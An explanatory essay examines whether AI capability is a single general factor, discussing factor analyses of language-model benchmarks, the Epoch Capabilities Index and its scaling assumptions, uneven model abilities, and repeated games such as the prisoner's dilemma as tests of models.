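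In 2008 a reader suggested a test based on optimising compilers, which make other programs faster and can also be run on themselves. If the first round adds a speed-up of r and each later round adds r times the previous gain, the compiler's final speed is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), times the original. With r at 0.5 the compiler ends up twice as fast, and as r approaches 1 the speed grows without limit. Real compilers gain something in the first round, very little in the second, and may get worse in the third. The reader suspected that each improvement in intelligence is also unique, never "more of the same".

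AI research now looks less discouraging than compilers did. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from using AI in research. However, the AI mostly assists human researchers, so it may be helping them find many separate improvements faster.

### A common factor without a common ability

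Hanson wrote in 2014 that "intelligence" just means the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. In his account, evolution filled the brain with useful modules, and most tasks need many of them. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. He compared the hope of inventing superintelligence in a single project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 hoping to forge "an industry".

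Hanson had worked in AI for nine years and had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. Since then, practically all language models have come to use the Transformer architecture. That doesn't necessarily count against him. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, attributes the Transformer's success to how well it suits training very large networks on the huge amounts of text available online. The Transformer made many things easier to learn, which doesn't show that they are all one thing.

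The usual evidence for a single intelligence is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Kovacs (2016) calls this perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a common factor called *g*. Hanson said that a factor like *g* would appear even if the modules varied independently.

Suppose minds have 100 modules whose quality varies independently and by the same amount. Each task uses 50 of them at random, and the score is the sum of their qualities. Any two tasks then share about 50 × 50/100 = 25 modules, so:

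correlation = shared modules / modules per task = 25/50 = 0.5

With twelve such tasks, a single weighted total captures (1 + 11 × 0.5)/12, or 54%, of the variation in all the scores. A psychologist would find a strong common factor, although none of the 100 modules is a general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument in 1916.

Thomson's model predicts that narrow tests will correlate weakly with other tests. A task that uses 10 modules shares about five with a task that uses 50, so their correlation should be only 5/√(10 × 50), or 0.22. Yet some very narrow tests are strongly related to *g*. The model is therefore too simple, but that doesn't mean a single all-purpose mechanism produces *g*. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) cite psychological and neural evidence that several mechanisms produce it.

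### Factor analyses of language models

AI benchmarks are also strongly correlated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so scores on a mathematics test predict scores on a coding test almost as well as scores on another coding test do. In Hanson's picture, a correlation of 0.73 would mean that each task uses about 73 of the 100 modules.

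Three recent studies each found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used standard benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity.

| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of all variance |
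| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 74.5% of shared variance |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% of all variance |

These samples mix older and newer models, which inflates the correlations. Among children aged four to eighteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it reduced the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was so small that the true reduction could be zero. Kearns used older open models and adjusted for size instead, which lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

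The number of factors also depends on the method, including the scale used for the scores. Zhu mentions earlier studies that found three and eight factors. Kearns found one factor with 72% of the shared variance using ordinary percentage scores. After a transformation that stretches the scale near the top and bottom, the largest two factors had 41% and 37%, even without adjusting for model size. But when Zhu tried a similar transformation on different data, the first factor's share rose to 91.8%.

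Zhu also tested how well a single number predicts new scores by removing one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the rest. For four benchmarks of paid work and practical tasks, a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain from using three factors was small but statistically clear with the methods that predicted best, and it reversed with methods based on decision trees. One number seems to capture most of the differences between these models, but probably not all of them.

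The creativity result suggests the same. In *AGC-Bench*, controlling for general reasoning ability only reduced the common factor's share from 81.5% to 76.8%. It should have removed most of the factor if reasoning ability explained why creative scores rise together. However, reasoning tests are imperfect, so some general ability may remain after the adjustment.

### One ability or a developer improving everything

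Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" one, models have a single underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve each one.

Suppose one team works on a model's translation and another on its chemistry, and each raises its score by ten points a year. If the scores start at 20 and 30, they reach 30 and 40 after one year and 40 and 50 after two. The scores are perfectly correlated over time, even though neither team's work helped the other. The contingent explanation therefore doesn't require the shared modules in Hanson's example.

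Epoch AI found a second, much weaker pattern in the scores. Some models were better than expected at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called this pattern "Claudiness" because the five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. The five that fitted it least were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. This slightly favours the contingent explanation, but the pattern was only borderline significant.

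To separate the explanations better, researchers could train a model further on one ability and test whether unrelated ones improve. They could also use tests that no developer is likely to have prepared for. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this by adapting three tests that psychologists use to assess particular mental functions. Across ten models, the average result correlated at 0.86 with ordinary benchmarks, which supports the idea of a broad common ability. But scores on a picture version of one test, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes, were almost unrelated to the benchmark average (0.09).

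People and models also found different things hard. In one test, they had to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. People mainly had trouble remembering their earlier moves, and did almost perfectly when given a record of them. Several models failed when the boxes appeared as pictures, even though they had the full record. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in which versions of the tests they found hard. The common factor among models may therefore differ from the one psychologists find among people.

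### How the Epoch index is made

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that each model has one level of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) predict the score of model m on benchmark b with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. The researchers fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks.

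The scale is arbitrary in the same way as a utility function. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged, as does adding 50 to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models set records in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI:

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
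|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Neighbouring intervals overlap a great deal, so the order of the last two is uncertain.

Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of these steps comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. If we square every capability score and adjust the formula to match, the predictions and the order of the models stay the same. But the first rise becomes 2,100 units and the second 2,900, so steady progress on the old scale becomes acceleration on the new one. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of this index,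 so it also depends on the formula.

Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity. The errors in their predictions show what it leaves out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that combining so many benchmarks also makes the result harder to interpret than a task length.

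The choice of benchmarks can also change the ranking. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index repeatedly within about a week. In the first version, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61. After the company dropped a benchmark that had become too easy and added new ones, Fable led by 57 to 55. After further additions, both models scored 53. Fable was stronger in knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra in automating workflows, so changing the mix of tests removed the gap.

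### Uneven abilities

A high average can hide weaknesses. In the box-searching test that Haznitrama and colleagues used, where a perfect score is 1, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as pictures and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. People who had a record of their moves scored about 0.98 on the picture versions.

Some models' scores also varied from run to run. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of the easier picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run would have been an unreliable measure of its ability.

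Mollick calls this kind of unevenness "jagged". In One Useful Thing, he describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lights into a games console. The model worked out how to control the keyboard and wrote six games, all on the first try. He still finds parts of many tasks where it does much worse than people, but says these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

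*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and scores each one separately, which shows how uneven a model's abilities are. Each ability counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

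Factor analysis could not have found this weakness. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with other scores and the test drops out of the analysis. Listing the abilities in advance avoids this problem, but adding up the scores can still hide the weakness. A system with no long-term memory and full marks elsewhere would score 90%, the same as a system that scored 90% on every ability. Hendrycks and co-authors warn that the first system would in effect have amnesia.

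It is also unclear whether categories developed for people suit language models. Kearns describes an earlier study of 591 language models, in which Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmarks into categories from the same theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. These categories did not fit the data acceptably. The statistical model that did fit had one general factor and a second factor that combined reading and writing with subject knowledge.

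### Repeated games as a test

If regular interactions make measurement possible, one could also test a system by having it play the same game repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

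Repeating the game can change this. Suppose there is a 75% chance of another round each time, so a game lasts four rounds on average, and the other player cooperates until you defect and then never does again. Always cooperating earns 12 points on average, while always defecting earns 5 + 3 = 8. If the chance of another round is only 25%, always defecting earns more, with an average of about 5.3 points compared with 4 for always cooperating. A good player has to weigh the immediate gain from defecting against the points lost later.

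Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, grouped people by their scores on a test of abstract patterns and had the members of each group play repeated games with each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally at first. Cooperation then rose to nearly 100% in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. The difference disappeared when further rounds were less likely, so the higher scorers were not simply nicer. This is good evidence that the pattern test measures something that also matters when people deal with each other.

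*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 and several other models of its generation. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, including the prisoner's dilemma. When an opponent defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Continuing to defect earns the most points against an opponent who keeps cooperating regardless, though it looks unforgiving.

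GPT-4 did worse at coordination. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to make the same choice but have different favourites. Suppose you earn 10 points for matching on your favourite, 7 for matching on the other player's, and nothing for a mismatch. If the other player alternates between the two for ten rounds, choosing your favourite every time earns 50 points and alternating with them earns 85. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its favourite. It could predict the alternation when the researchers asked it to, and its play improved when they asked for a prediction before each choice. An ordinary test of pattern recognition would have missed that GPT-4 could work out the pattern but tended not to act on it.

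Newer results suggest that the link between test scores and cooperation may not carry over from people to AI. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models decide whether to contribute points to a shared pot. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while the reasoning model o1, which scores about 14 points higher on the Epoch index, contributed only 20% of the time. A selfish player does better in a single round by keeping the points, so o1 may have understood the game. But even in repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

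### The opponent's part in the score

A player's score in a game also depends on the other players. These are the points three simple programs would earn over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs above. "Tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against tit for tat | Against one that always defects |
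|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the three opponents are equally common, always defecting comes first, with an average of 24.7 points to tit for tat's 23. If half the opponents play tit for tat and a quarter play each of the other two strategies, tit for tat wins by 24.75 to 22. Because the same programs rank differently against different mixes of opponents, a tester has to choose which opponents to include and how to weight them. Giving every conceivable opponent equal weight would bring back the no-free-lunch problem.

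The human experiments have this problem too. Proto and his co-authors matched high scorers with other high scorers, so each benefited from cooperative partners as well as from their own ability. In a follow-up, they mixed the groups, and the lower scorers gained more than the higher scorers lost. Someone who judged the players by their earnings would have seen the lower scorers improve just because they had different partners.

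A fixed panel of opponents makes scores comparable, and reporting results against each opponent separately shows where a system does well. But developers can train for a panel they know in advance. Letting AI models play each other avoids a fixed panel, but it can reward similarity instead of skill. Two copies of a program that always picks the first option will coordinate in every round, though neither has learned anything about the other.
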